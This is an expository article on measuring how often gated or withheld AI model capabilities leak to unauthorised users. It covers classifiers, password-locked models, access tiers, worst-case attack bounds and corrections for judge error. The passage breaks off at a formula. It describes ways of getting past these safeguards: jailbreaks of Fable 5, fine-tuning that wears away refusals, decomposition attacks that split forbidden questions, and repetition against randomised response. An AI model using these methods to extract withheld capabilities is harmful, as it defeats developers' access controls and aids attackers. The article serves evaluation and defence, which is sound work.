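# Measuring the worst-case leakage of conditionally withheld model behaviour

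## Withheld behaviours, gates and leaks

Conditional withholding means building or deploying an AI model so that it performs a task for certain users and refuses it, or does it worse, for everyone else. The task usually has both protective and harmful uses. The standard example is finding an exploitable flaw in software, since the person asking may intend to fix the flaw or to break in through it. A *withheld behaviour* is something the model can do but its developer intends it to do only under a stated condition. The *gate* is whatever enforces the condition, and the *key* is the password, account status or setting that opens the gate. An *unauthorised user* is anyone who interacts with the model without a valid key, and a *leak* is any occasion when such a user obtains the withheld behaviour.

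On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The two therefore share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Fable 5 went to the general public, and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. A set of *classifiers* kept those capabilities from Fable's users. These are separate AI systems that look for requests on topics such as cybersecurity and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. More than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered this switch, and in those sessions the public had, in effect, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models later that month and then restored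 them.

### Selective access in practice

In the same week, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the leading developers were converging on this strategy. OpenAI had begun piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February, relaxing restrictions for people whose identity and work the company has checked. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the wording of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code does not show whether it comes from the code's maintainer or an intruder.

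By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the boundaries between them with two requests. The default GPT-5.5 would not write a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, but GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote one. The Trusted Access version declined to run the demonstration against a live server, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller set of partners, ran it. OpenAI trained that variant mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable, so the public model already had most of the ability that the vetted partners received.

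The current tiers are Daybreak Blue, which switches off the system that screens cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red, which gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each configuration completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% with the screening on and 2.0% with it off. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. The general model therefore had two gates, the outer screening and the refusals it learned in training, and the refusals accounted for nearly all the withholding on these requests. The screening is useful for requests that get past the model's own refusals, and a list of plainly worded requests contains few of those.

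OpenAI has kept to this pattern since. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a successor on 5 November 2026. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that the model went at first to a small number of approved customers. GPT-6.2 Cyber followed on 2 December. Eligible customers can use it early, and according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026), OpenAI has not said when it will make the model more widely available.

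Anthropic's counterpart is the Cyber Verification Program. It began with reduced safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet models for approved organisations, at a single level. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), dated 6 October, replaced that level with three and added the Mythos models, while the generally available models kept safeguards that block most cyber work. The rules for each tier appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a support page:

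| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 |

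Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are prohibited in every tier. For other activities, whether a user is authorised depends on both the user's tier and the behaviour. A malware analyst with Defense Access is authorised for malware analysis but not for exploit development, so an exploit she extracts from the model is a leak, whereas a Red Team customer is allowed to obtain the same exploit. An evaluator therefore has to specify the behaviour and the tier before counting leaks.

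### Kinds of gate

The simplest gate is an instruction in the *system prompt*, the text that a model reads before the user's first message. A company that builds a product on someone else's model writes this prompt and can, for example, tell the model to discuss salaries only with staff who give a code word. The instruction and the user's messages are both text in the model's input, and the model applies the condition only because it was trained to favour the company's text. When this gate fails, the model follows the user instead and does the task with its full ability. A user who coaxes the model into reciting its instructions also learns the code word.

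A developer can train the condition into the model's weights, using many examples in which a password precedes a good answer and many without the password in which the answer is a refusal or a poor attempt. Researchers who study hidden capabilities use this method to build *password-locked models*, which imitate a weaker model until the password appears. The gate is a learned association, and it fails when an input unlike the training examples produces the good answer without the password.

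Classifiers are separate from the model. They check the request, the response or both, and the service acts on the result. If a classifier misses a request, the main model receives it, and the only remaining safeguard is the model's own refusals. A service that blocks a detected request gives the unauthorised user nothing, whereas Fable 5 gives that user an answer from Opus 4.8, which is itself a capable model. A leak from Fable 5 is therefore help beyond what Opus 4.8 would have given, and a judge who compares the output with a blank refusal will count too many leaks. Fable 5 also informs users whenever it hands over a request. Honest customers need that notice, but attackers can use it to learn which attempts the classifier caught.

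Trained refusals and classifiers usually have to guess who is asking from what the person writes. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that this is their central flaw, since an attacker can make up the context. He proposes that a classifier assign each output to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and that the service then check whether the user's verified credentials cover that category. An institutional affiliation is harder to fake than a job description in a prompt. The proposal could also help against *decomposition attacks*, in which the attacker splits a forbidden question into technical questions that each look harmless. A content filter that refused these questions would be useless to biologists, whereas a credential check can refuse them to strangers and still answer a recognised laboratory. The scheme still depends on the classifier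 putting each output in the right category, so an attacker who can disguise virology as something else avoids the credential check. Wybitul suggests building the classifier into the model as a small expert module that holds the specialist knowledge and triggers the check when it activates, but he has not tested this in a large language model.

A server can also choose which weights to use based on the account. An *adapter* is a small set of additional weights that a server loads on top of a base model. A provider could train the withheld skill into an adapter and attach it only to requests from approved accounts. The serving software enforces the condition, so a routing error gives an unapproved account the whole skill at once. The design also doesn't withhold anything the base model can do without the adapter. Daybreak Red applies the same principle to an entire model.

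The last kind applies a key to the model's internal arithmetic. In the strictest version, the developer scrambles the weights, and the model computes nonsense until the key unscrambles them. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes a lighter version that leaves the weights alone and acts on the *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which the model's last layer computes its next word. Code just before that layer reorders, flips and reflects those numbers, using a pattern that changes with each request and depends on a secret held by the server. If the request has the correct key, the code reverses these changes. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of about 1.25 million without a key and 31 with it. In deployment, the system answers requests that lack a key with a fixed block message instead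 of generating text.

Khan gave the model three roles (general, code and mathematics) with a key for each, and the wrong role's key still produced useful answers to between 3% and 8% of prompts. These tests are small, but they show that a user with one key can get some answers meant for another. The scheme also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt but cannot remove the scrambling code, though someone with a copy of the files could delete it.

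### SudoLM, a worked example

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, put a password into the weights of three Llama models and wrote down what the password should do. They divide the knowledge stored in the model, κ, into a public part and a privileged part. With λ for the key and x for the user's request, the model f should behave as follows:

$$
f(\lambda, x) = \begin{cases} f(\lambda, x \mid \kappa_{\text{priv}}, \kappa_{\text{pub}}) & \text{if the key is present} \\ f(x \mid \kappa_{\text{pub}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
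$$

When x is a request for privileged knowledge, the second line amounts to a refusal. The formula describes the intended behaviour. The network itself is not divided into two stores, and the privileged knowledge is in the weights whichever line applies.

The training method is direct preference optimisation, which works from pairs of answers to the same request, a preferred one (y_w) and a rejected one (y_l). For a privileged request with the key in front, the quantity to minimise is

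$$
-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \quad \text{where } \Delta(y) = \log f_\theta(y \mid \lambda, x) - \log f_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \lambda, x)
$$

Here f_θ is the model in training and f_ref is a frozen copy of its starting point, so Δ(y) measures how much training has raised the probability of an answer y. The constant β controls how far f_θ may move from f_ref, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one. When the key is present, the detailed answer is preferred and the refusal is rejected, and when it is absent, the preference is reversed. The key is a string of ten random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), which an authorised user puts in the system prompt.

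Liu and colleagues locked medical advice from about 7,320 exchanges on an online forum, and knowledge of a tenth of the 200 invented authors covered by the TOFU question set. With the key, the Llama 3 version scored 92.5 on the medical questions, compared with 91.8 for the same model trained on medical data without a lock. For the locked model without the key, the results table lists only "Refusal".

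In their access-control results for the invented authors, the reported baselines imply a test set of 400 protected questions asked without the key and 4,000 questions that the model should answer. The Llama 3 version reached 98.88% precision (the share of its answers that it was right to give), 95.30% recall and 94.75% accuracy. This implies that it answered about 43 of the 400 questions it should have refused, or 11%. The equivalent rate is about 17% for the smaller Llama 2 model and 1% for the larger one. On the medical questions, the rate is below 1% for all three models. Some of the 43 answers may have been wrong, in which case the true leak rate is lower. The F1 score of 97, the usual summary of precision and recall, does not reveal the leak rate because nine in ten of the test questions called for an answer.

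To test robustness, Liu and colleagues tried ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths. The models refused every privileged question, which is hard to reconcile with the answers they gave when there was no key at all. Thirty guesses had almost no chance of finding the right key, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 keys of ten tokens. The result rules out a model that accepts any random string as a key. It leaves open whether someone could get the medical advice without a key by rewording the question.

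### Withheld, removed, stolen

Withholding differs from removal. *Unlearning* methods try to take a piece of knowledge out of a trained model, leaving the rest intact, so that no user can get it back. SudoLM used TOFU, which was made to test unlearning methods, to test a lock instead. A model that has lost a skill and a model that conceals it may give identical refusals, so they are easy to confuse from outside. Wybitul notes that many unlearning methods turn out to mask knowledge instead of removing it, which means they unintentionally act as gates. An attacker who wants a removed behaviour must teach it to the model again, but one who wants a withheld behaviour only has to find the input, or the small change to the weights, that brings it out. A developer who wants to serve vetted users from the same weights cannot use removal, because those users need the behaviour.

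A leak also differs from the theft of a key. If a criminal takes over a penetration tester's account, the gate works as designed but opens for the wrong person. Developers treat this as a serious danger. OpenAI has required hardware security keys on individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026. Anthropic requires approved users of its developer console to switch off API keys (the long strings by which programs log in) for the two higher tiers. For Defense Access, it allows only keys that expire within seven days, and only until 15 December 2026. Anthropic also forbids lending access, so an approved security firm may use the model for a client, but the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

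The rate of account theft depends on passwords, staff and phishing, so the evidence for it comes from security audits and incident records, not from prompting the model. Gate failure is a property of the model and the safeguards around it, and an evaluator can test it directly. The chance that an outsider gets the behaviour by either route is at most the sum of the two chances, so a good result on one alone does not bound the total. Guessing a password, or talking the model into revealing it, counts as gate failure because the attacker started without credentials. The damage from a theft depends on the design. A provider can close a stolen account within minutes, but SudoLM has one fixed key in its weights, and once that key circulates, anyone can use it to unlock the model until the developer retrains it.

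### What the attacker can reach

An attacker's prospects depend on what the provider lets users touch, and it helps to distinguish four levels of access.

1. With *chat only*, the attacker sends text and reads text. Each attempt yields a response, a refusal or a notice of blocking, and he can use what he reads to choose the next attempt.
2. With *chat plus token probabilities or visible reasoning*, he also sees how likely the model was to choose each word, or the working it wrote before answering. Two refusals that look the same in a chat window may differ here. If a change of wording raises the probability that the answer begins with "Sure" from one in a million to one in a thousand, the attacker knows that he is getting warmer.
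3. A *fine-tuning service* lets customers upload examples, on which the provider trains a private copy of the model. The attacker never sees the weights but can alter them, and so can wear away a trained refusal or a learned password. Classifiers and account checks stay in place, provided that the service applies them to private copies.
4. With *full weights*, he has the model on his own computers. Every gate outside the weights is gone, including classifiers, account checks and Khan's scrambling code. Only what training put into the weights still stands in his way, and he can retrain or edit it as often as he likes with nobody watching.

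The same gate can therefore be strong at one level and absent at another. Fable 5's classifiers protect a model that Anthropic hosts, but they would not protect one that people could download. SudoLM's lock would at least be present in a downloaded copy.

### Average scores and determined attackers

Most published figures about gates are averages over a fixed list of requests. Examples include OpenAI's 1.5%, the SudoLM accuracies and Anthropic's evaluations of Fable 5. In the Fable 5 tests, which involved no attempt to evade the classifiers, the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Such averages describe what happens when a user asks plainly and accepts the first answer. They are useful because a gate that fails on plain requests needs no further study.

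A determined attacker differs from that user in ways the average does not capture. He does not draw his requests at random from the evaluator's list, and he uses each response to choose his next attempt. He needs only one success, even after a thousand failed wordings, and that success may work for other requests too. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of withheld behaviours, so its finder can pass it to people with no skill of their own. Two gates with the same average leakage can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist him. Suppose each leaks on one request in a thousand. In the first gate, the leaks are scattered accidents that nobody can predict or repeat. In the second, they all come from one phrasing, which works every time for anyone who finds it.

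Fable 5 shows how far apart the two measurements can be. It scored perfectly on tests with no attempt at evasion, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial testing window. Anthropic concedes that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible and says it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. An evaluator therefore has to specify limits on the attacker's queries, time, computing power and access, and then find the highest probability of a leak that any attacker could achieve within those limits.

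## The quantity an evaluator is trying to bound

### From one prompt to the worst case

A language model normally samples its answers at random, so the same prompt can bring a refusal on one occasion and the withheld behaviour on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Let x be the prompt, M(x) the distribution of answers that the gated system gives to it, and s(o) a function that equals 1 if the output o is a leak and 0 if it is not. Then

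$$
p(x) = \Pr_{o \sim M(x)}\,[\,s(o) = 1\,]
$$

An evaluator can estimate p(x) by sending the same prompt many times and counting the leaks. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have probabilities above zero but below 1%, including jailbreaks that models usually refuse, so one refusal is weak evidence that a prompt is harmless.

The *leak rate* is the average of p(x) over prompts drawn from a stated distribution D:

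$$
L(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x)\,]
$$

Its value depends on D as much as on the model. OpenAI's 1.5% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a list of plainly worded requests, and a list of known jailbreaks could give a very different result for the same system.

If an attacker sends one prompt N times and the answers are independent, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p(x))^N. For a p(x) of 0.001 and 1,000 attempts, that is 63%. When the prompts differ, the result depends on how the elicitation probabilities are spread as well as on their average. For example, the two gates compared earlier both leak on one request in a thousand. An attacker who picks a wording at random and repeats it 1,000 times gets a leak 63% of the time from the gate where every wording has a p(x) of 0.001, but only 0.1% of the time from the gate where one wording in a thousand always works and the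 rest never do.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed this gap between average and spread in an experiment with 100 harmful requests. They varied the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are. The average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. At temperature zero a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so repeating a failed prompt doesn't help the attacker. At higher temperatures repetition does help, but the single-attempt average doesn't measure how much.

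Worst-case leakage drops the assumption that the attacker draws his prompts from a fixed distribution. An attack strategy A is a rule that chooses each new prompt in the light of every response so far. For a class C of strategies and a budget B,

$$
W(C, B) = \sup_{A \in C,\ \text{cost}(A) \le B} \Pr\,[\,A \text{ obtains at least one leak}\,]
$$

The probability accounts for the randomness in the model's answers and in the strategy's choices. The supremum is the smallest number that no strategy in the class exceeds. It is used instead of a maximum because there may be no best strategy, only an endless series of slightly better ones. C fixes the attacker's level of access, tools and knowledge of the defence, while B limits the attacker's queries, hours and computing power.

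C should not contain every conceivable rule. If it did, it would include "send the wording that works", and W for a single query would be the largest p(x) of any prompt. Every password-locked model would fail, since "type the password" is also a rule. For passwords, the evaluator can solve this by fixing the strategy before drawing the key at random, and calculating the probability over that draw as well. Each guess at a key of ten random tokens then has almost no chance of success. This does not work for jailbreaks, because nobody draws a model's weak phrasings at random. The evaluator has to limit C to strategies that someone could write down without already knowing this model's weaknesses, such as a named search algorithm or a team of stated size and skill. The time spent finding the wording then counts towards B.

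A leakage figure can't be interpreted without C and B, because the same gate can produce almost any value. W is zero with no queries and approaches 1 with unlimited queries, as long as the attacker can reach one prompt with a p(x) above zero. A leakage of 2% would be an excellent result against a million queries from skilled attackers but a poor one against a single plain question. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a drug trial that sets three-year survival on one treatment against two-year survival on another. Both figures may be accurate, but they can't be meaningfully compared. They ask evaluators to state the criterion of success, the distribution of attackers' goals and the conditions of the attack, because these choices define the quantity that an observed success rate estimates.

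Enlarging C or B cannot lower W. A bound that holds for attackers who see token probabilities therefore also holds for those who see only text, but a bound for chat users does not cover customers of a fine-tuning service. A successful attack shows that W is at least as high as that attack's success rate. A failed attack is much weaker evidence about W, because another strategy in the class might succeed and a finite test leaves statistical uncertainty even about the strategy that failed.

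### One query, one attacker, the whole population

Suppose a service leaks on one attack query in 100,000 and the attempts are independent. An attacker with 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of a leak. If 10,000 such attackers try, about 100 will succeed, and at least one success is practically certain. The developer could truthfully publish a leak rate of 0.001% per query, 1% per attacker or practically 100% across all attackers. Where a single leak would be catastrophic, the last figure is the relevant one. Jones and colleagues note that safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

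Multiplying the per-attacker probability by the number of attackers gives an upper bound for the population only if the attackers don't share what they learn. If finding a working phrase takes 1,500 queries and the provider closes each account after 1,000, every lone attacker fails, which makes both the per-attacker probability and the bound for 10,000 attackers zero. But two attackers who share notes have 2,000 queries between them and succeed. An evaluator should therefore treat people who communicate as one attacker with a pooled budget. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, every reader benefits from the finder's budget and needs only one query.

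### Partial recovery

Many withheld behaviours come in degrees. A model under attack may solve some of the security tasks it could solve when unlocked, or solve them less well. The natural measure is *recovered capability*, which places the attacked score S on a scale between the locked floor and the unlocked ceiling:

$$
R = \frac{S_{\text{attacked}} - S_{\text{floor}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{floor}}}
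$$

If the locked model solves 10% of the tasks, the unlocked model 60% and the attacked model 35%, then R = (35 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.5, which means the attack has recovered half of what the gate withholds.

The three scores have to come from the same tasks under the same conditions. If the attacker gets ten tries at each task and the unlocked model gets one, R can exceed 1 even though the attack has uncovered nothing extra. R can also be negative, when a contorted prompt makes the model do worse than it would if the attacker had simply asked. R becomes unreliable as the floor nears the ceiling. An error of five points in the attacked score moves R by 0.1 when the gap is 50 points and by 1 when the gap is five.

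An R of 0.5 can also describe different dangers. The attack may restore full performance on half the tasks and none on the rest, or it may give the attacker an even chance on each task that the unlocked model can do. In the second case, an attacker who can check his results, for example by running an exploit, can recover nearly all of the capability by retrying. To include graded behaviour in the definition of W, the evaluator chooses a threshold before testing and counts an attack as a leak when R reaches it. Using several thresholds gives a curve of worst-case probabilities, with a lower probability of recovering four-fifths of the capability than of recovering a fifth.

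### Help that was available anyway

An attacker may extract something that he could have got from another model. Whether this had happened became an urgent question in June 2026, when Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

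The argument for not counting such outputs is that they add no harm, since the attacker is no better off than before. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so a bypass can unlock those requests without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic has since made capability gain over existing tools one of the criteria in its proposed severity scale for jailbreaks.

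There are still good reasons to count them. The developer meant the gate to block these requests, and it did not. Success on a task that every model can do doesn't show whether a bypass unlocks only routine work or everything, so the Amazon finding is weak evidence of what the technique would have done on harder tasks. The baseline also moves as public models improve, so outputs that once counted stop counting, and an unchanged gate appears to get better every year.

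Evaluators should report two figures. The breach rate shows whether the gate enforces its own rule. The gain over public tools shows how much capability a breach adds. For the second figure, the floor in R should be the score of the locked system or of the best public alternative, whichever is higher, and the report should name and date that alternative. If a public model already solved 30% of the tasks in the example above, the recovered share would fall from 50% to 17%. The tasks should include some that no public model can do.

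Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The remaining leak rate of under 1% is for one known technique and is not an upper bound on W, because an attacker can use a different technique.

### When the judge is wrong

The function s(o) stands for the truth about an output, but an evaluator with thousands of outputs usually has to rely on a judge, often another AI model. Suppose 10,000 attempts contain one true leak and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. The judge will raise about 100 false alarms, and the evaluator will report a leak rate of about 1% when the true rate is 0.01%. Searching makes this worse, because an attack that keeps sampling until the judge flags an output will soon appear to beat even a perfect gate. Among 100 harmless outputs, there is a 63%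 chance of at least one false alarm.

The standard correction comes from medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges. It needs the judge's sensitivity Se, the share of true leaks it catches, and its specificity Sp, the share of harmless outputs it passes. If θ is the true leak rate, the judge will on average report r = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp). Solving for θ gives

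$$
\hat\theta = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}
$$

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, one leak in 10,000 produces an expected reported rate of 1.0089%, and the formula turns this back into 0.01%. The trouble lies in the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

$$
\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}
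$$

Here n is the number of attempts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless outputs and true leaks that people labelled to measure the judge. With 10,000 attempts and 1,000 labelled harmless outputs, the standard error is about 37 leaks per 10,000, when the true value is one. Most of that error comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate to within one in 10,000 would take about a million labelled outputs. It is far less work to have people read the hundred or so outputs that the judge flagged, which removes the false alarms. Evaluators can then mix known leaks in among the outputs to measure how many the judge misses.

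Real judges can miss many harmful outputs. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 outputs. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful outputs, and 83.5% of its flags were correct, which implies that it flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model prompted to act as a judge, flagged about 1% of the harmless outputs but caught 17% of the harmful ones, so it would probably have missed the one leak in the example.

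Gao proposes a simpler correction, which multiplies the classifier's reported rate by its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This works only if leaks are about as common in the test as harmful outputs were in Gao's labelled sample, roughly 45%. In a test of 10,000 outputs with one leak, the same classifier would raise about 1,600 false alarms, and multiplying by its precision of 0.835 would still give an estimate of more than 1,300 leaks.

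The standard correction magnifies every error when a judge is little better than chance, because it divides by Se + Sp − 1, which is then close to zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a value of 0.094 for a judge marking one model's answers to biology questions, which multiplies errors about elevenfold. The same judge reached 0.382 on a different model's answers to questions in the same subject. Evaluators who measure a judge on one model and reuse the result for another can rank the models in the wrong order. This happened in Fiedler's case study, where the corrected estimate put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence. A developer who compares a gate before and after a repair runs the same risk if the repair changes how the model words its answers.

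The estimate can also be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a work on screening tests, points out that this happens whenever the reported rate is below the judge's false-positive rate. In the running example, 90 flags instead of 101 would give an estimate of −11 leaks. Rounding the estimate up to zero does not show that the gate is sound.

A related difficulty is how to interpret a judge that reports no leaks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught about a fifth of the faults in transaction agents and reported none on one test set. The paper calls a near-zero rate from such a judge uninformative, which is a little too strong if the judge's misses are independent. The judge would usually miss one or two true leaks, but it would miss all of ten only 11% of the time.

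Attacks also change the judge's error rates, and labelling more ordinary outputs does not help with that. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels on outputs from several kinds of attack and found four judges performing close to chance. One was the classifier that agreed with people on 90% of Gao's outputs. It was right on only 45% of the answers that a Llama model gave to unaltered harmful requests. Part of the gap comes from selection, because people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, and these contain an unusually large share of hard cases. Judge errors can still seriously distort rankings of attacks. In one comparison, an attack that samples many variants of a request fell from the highest success rate to the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

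Errors in the other direction hide real leaks. When Gao added a one-sentence refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer, the prompted judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the general problem, in which error rates from a convenient sample lead to the wrong correction if the riskiest items are also the hardest to judge. The labelled outputs should therefore come from the attack under test.

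### Harmless answers that add up

A judge who reads one output at a time can assess every output correctly and still miss a decomposition attack. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to defraud elderly people. A model that refuses to explain how may still answer questions about which scams commonly target the elderly, where to meet older people and how to gain a person's trust. Resistance to jailbreaks does not prevent this, because the attacker never needs a forbidden output.

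Glukhov and colleagues therefore measure what the attacker learns. Let q be the forbidden question, a* its correct answer and h everything he has gathered from the model. The *impermissible information leakage* is

$$
\text{IIL} = p(a^* \mid h, q)\,\log \frac{p(a^* \mid h, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)}
$$

where p is the probability that he assigns to the correct answer. The logarithm measures the growth in his confidence, and the factor in front discounts growth that leaves him doubtful. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the leakage is 1.98 in one case and 0.02 in the other. His starting belief plays the part of the locked floor, so whatever he knew already does not count.

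The experiment used 744 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from WMDP, a proxy test for hazardous knowledge. Safety filters would have blocked all of them if the attacker had asked directly. A small model broke each question into subquestions, sent at most six of them to a much larger model behind several filters, and then answered the original question itself. For comparison, an automated jailbreak called PAIR had the small model rewrite a single prompt repeatedly under the same limit. Breaking up the questions yielded more information on average and set off the filters less often. On one biology question, it raised the small model's confidence in the right answer from 10% to 98.5%. The method also worked against a Llama model whose WMDP score had fallen from 66% to 38% after unlearning.

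These results show that filters which examine one exchange at a time let useful information through. They are weaker evidence about what a criminal could build, because the small model only had to recognise the right answer among four options, and subject experts had not considered the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous. Some of the gain may also come from working in steps, since the baseline was the small model's immediate answer. The attack often failed where a question depended on a particular piece of code or asked for a bare fact that cannot be split. Even so, an evaluator who wants W to cover decomposition has to apply s to what the attacker finally assembles from all their conversations, not to single outputs.

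Glukhov and colleagues then ask what it would take to guarantee a limit. They average the leakage over the model's random answers to k questions, written here as I(π; h_k) for an attacker with starting beliefs π, and require that

$$
\sup_{\pi \in \Phi,\ q_1, \dots, q_k} I(\pi; h_k) \le \varepsilon
$$

This has the same form as W. The set of possible starting beliefs Φ replaces the attacker class, the k questions are the budget, and a quantity of information replaces a probability.

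If no single exchange can leak more than ε, the theorem limits the leakage from k exchanges to kε plus a term for the dependence between answers. That term can be larger than kε. For example, if one answer contains a random number and another contains a secret code with that number added to it, neither reveals anything about the code alone, but together they reveal all of it. The term is zero when the answers are independent given the secret. The theorem also assumes that the attacker chooses all k questions in advance, whereas the attacker in the experiment wrote its second round of questions after reading the first answers.

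*Randomised response* is one way to meet the limit. The provider returns the model's real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise, where

$$
t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{I_{\max}},\ 1\right)
$$

and I_max is the most that one real answer can leak on average, for the worst question and the worst starting beliefs. A blank leaks nothing, so the expected leakage falls to at most ε. Honest users receive real answers with the same probability t, so the system keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness to them. With an I_max of 2 and a limit of 0.1, they get a blank 95% of the time. Holding the total for six questions to 0.1 pushes t below 1%, even if the dependence term is zero. Patience also defeats the coin: at t = 5%, an attacker who asks the same question 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing the answer. This is consistent with the theorem, which for 20 exchanges allows a leakage of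 2, the whole of I_max.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism meeting their limit similarly restricts what honest users can learn. These users can learn a great deal only about matters that the forbidden answer does not settle, or if the exchange makes an attacker more confident of permitted conclusions. A security researcher who needs the same facts as an intruder learns little more than ε. Conditional withholding spares people with a key from this restriction, because the provider can apply the mechanism only to those without one, but it still restricts honest users in that group. The guarantee would still depend on I_max, which nobody can calculate for a large model because it involves every possible question and every state of prior knowledge. Attacks can only give a lower bound on I_max, and a provider who sets it too low will choose a t that is too high to keep leakage under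 the promised limit.

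## Estimating leaks too rare to observe

An evaluator can often specify the distribution D of attempts, for example by having a program pick requests at random from a large collection. The leak rate L(D), the proportion of such attempts that leak, is unknown, but statistics gives exact bounds on it even if nothing leaked in the test. These bounds do not cover an attacker who searches for weak spots, because the attacker's attempts follow a different distribution.

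### Counting leaks

If each attempt leaks with probability L, independently of the others, the chance of n attempts without a leak is (1 − L)^n. The higher the leak rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$
(1-L)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}
$$

Taking logarithms gives a simple approximation of the bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − L) is close to −L when L is small, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10 clean attempts, the exact bound is 26% and the approximation is 30%. After 100, they are 2.95% and 3%.

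Zero leaks in 3,000 attempts therefore gives a bound of about 1 in 1,000, and a bound of 1 in a million takes about three million clean attempts. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% changes the bound to about 4.6/n, so reaching the same bound takes only about 50% more attempts.

The 95% means that if the true leak rate is above the bound, fewer than one test in twenty would show no leaks. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, since that also depends on how plausible a leaky gate was before the test. A test with no leaks also cannot distinguish between rates below the bound. For example, a gate that leaks once in 100,000 attempts has a 97% chance of showing no leaks in 3,000 attempts.

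When k of the n attempts leak, the standard tool is the *Clopper-Pearson interval*, whose ends solve two equations:

$$
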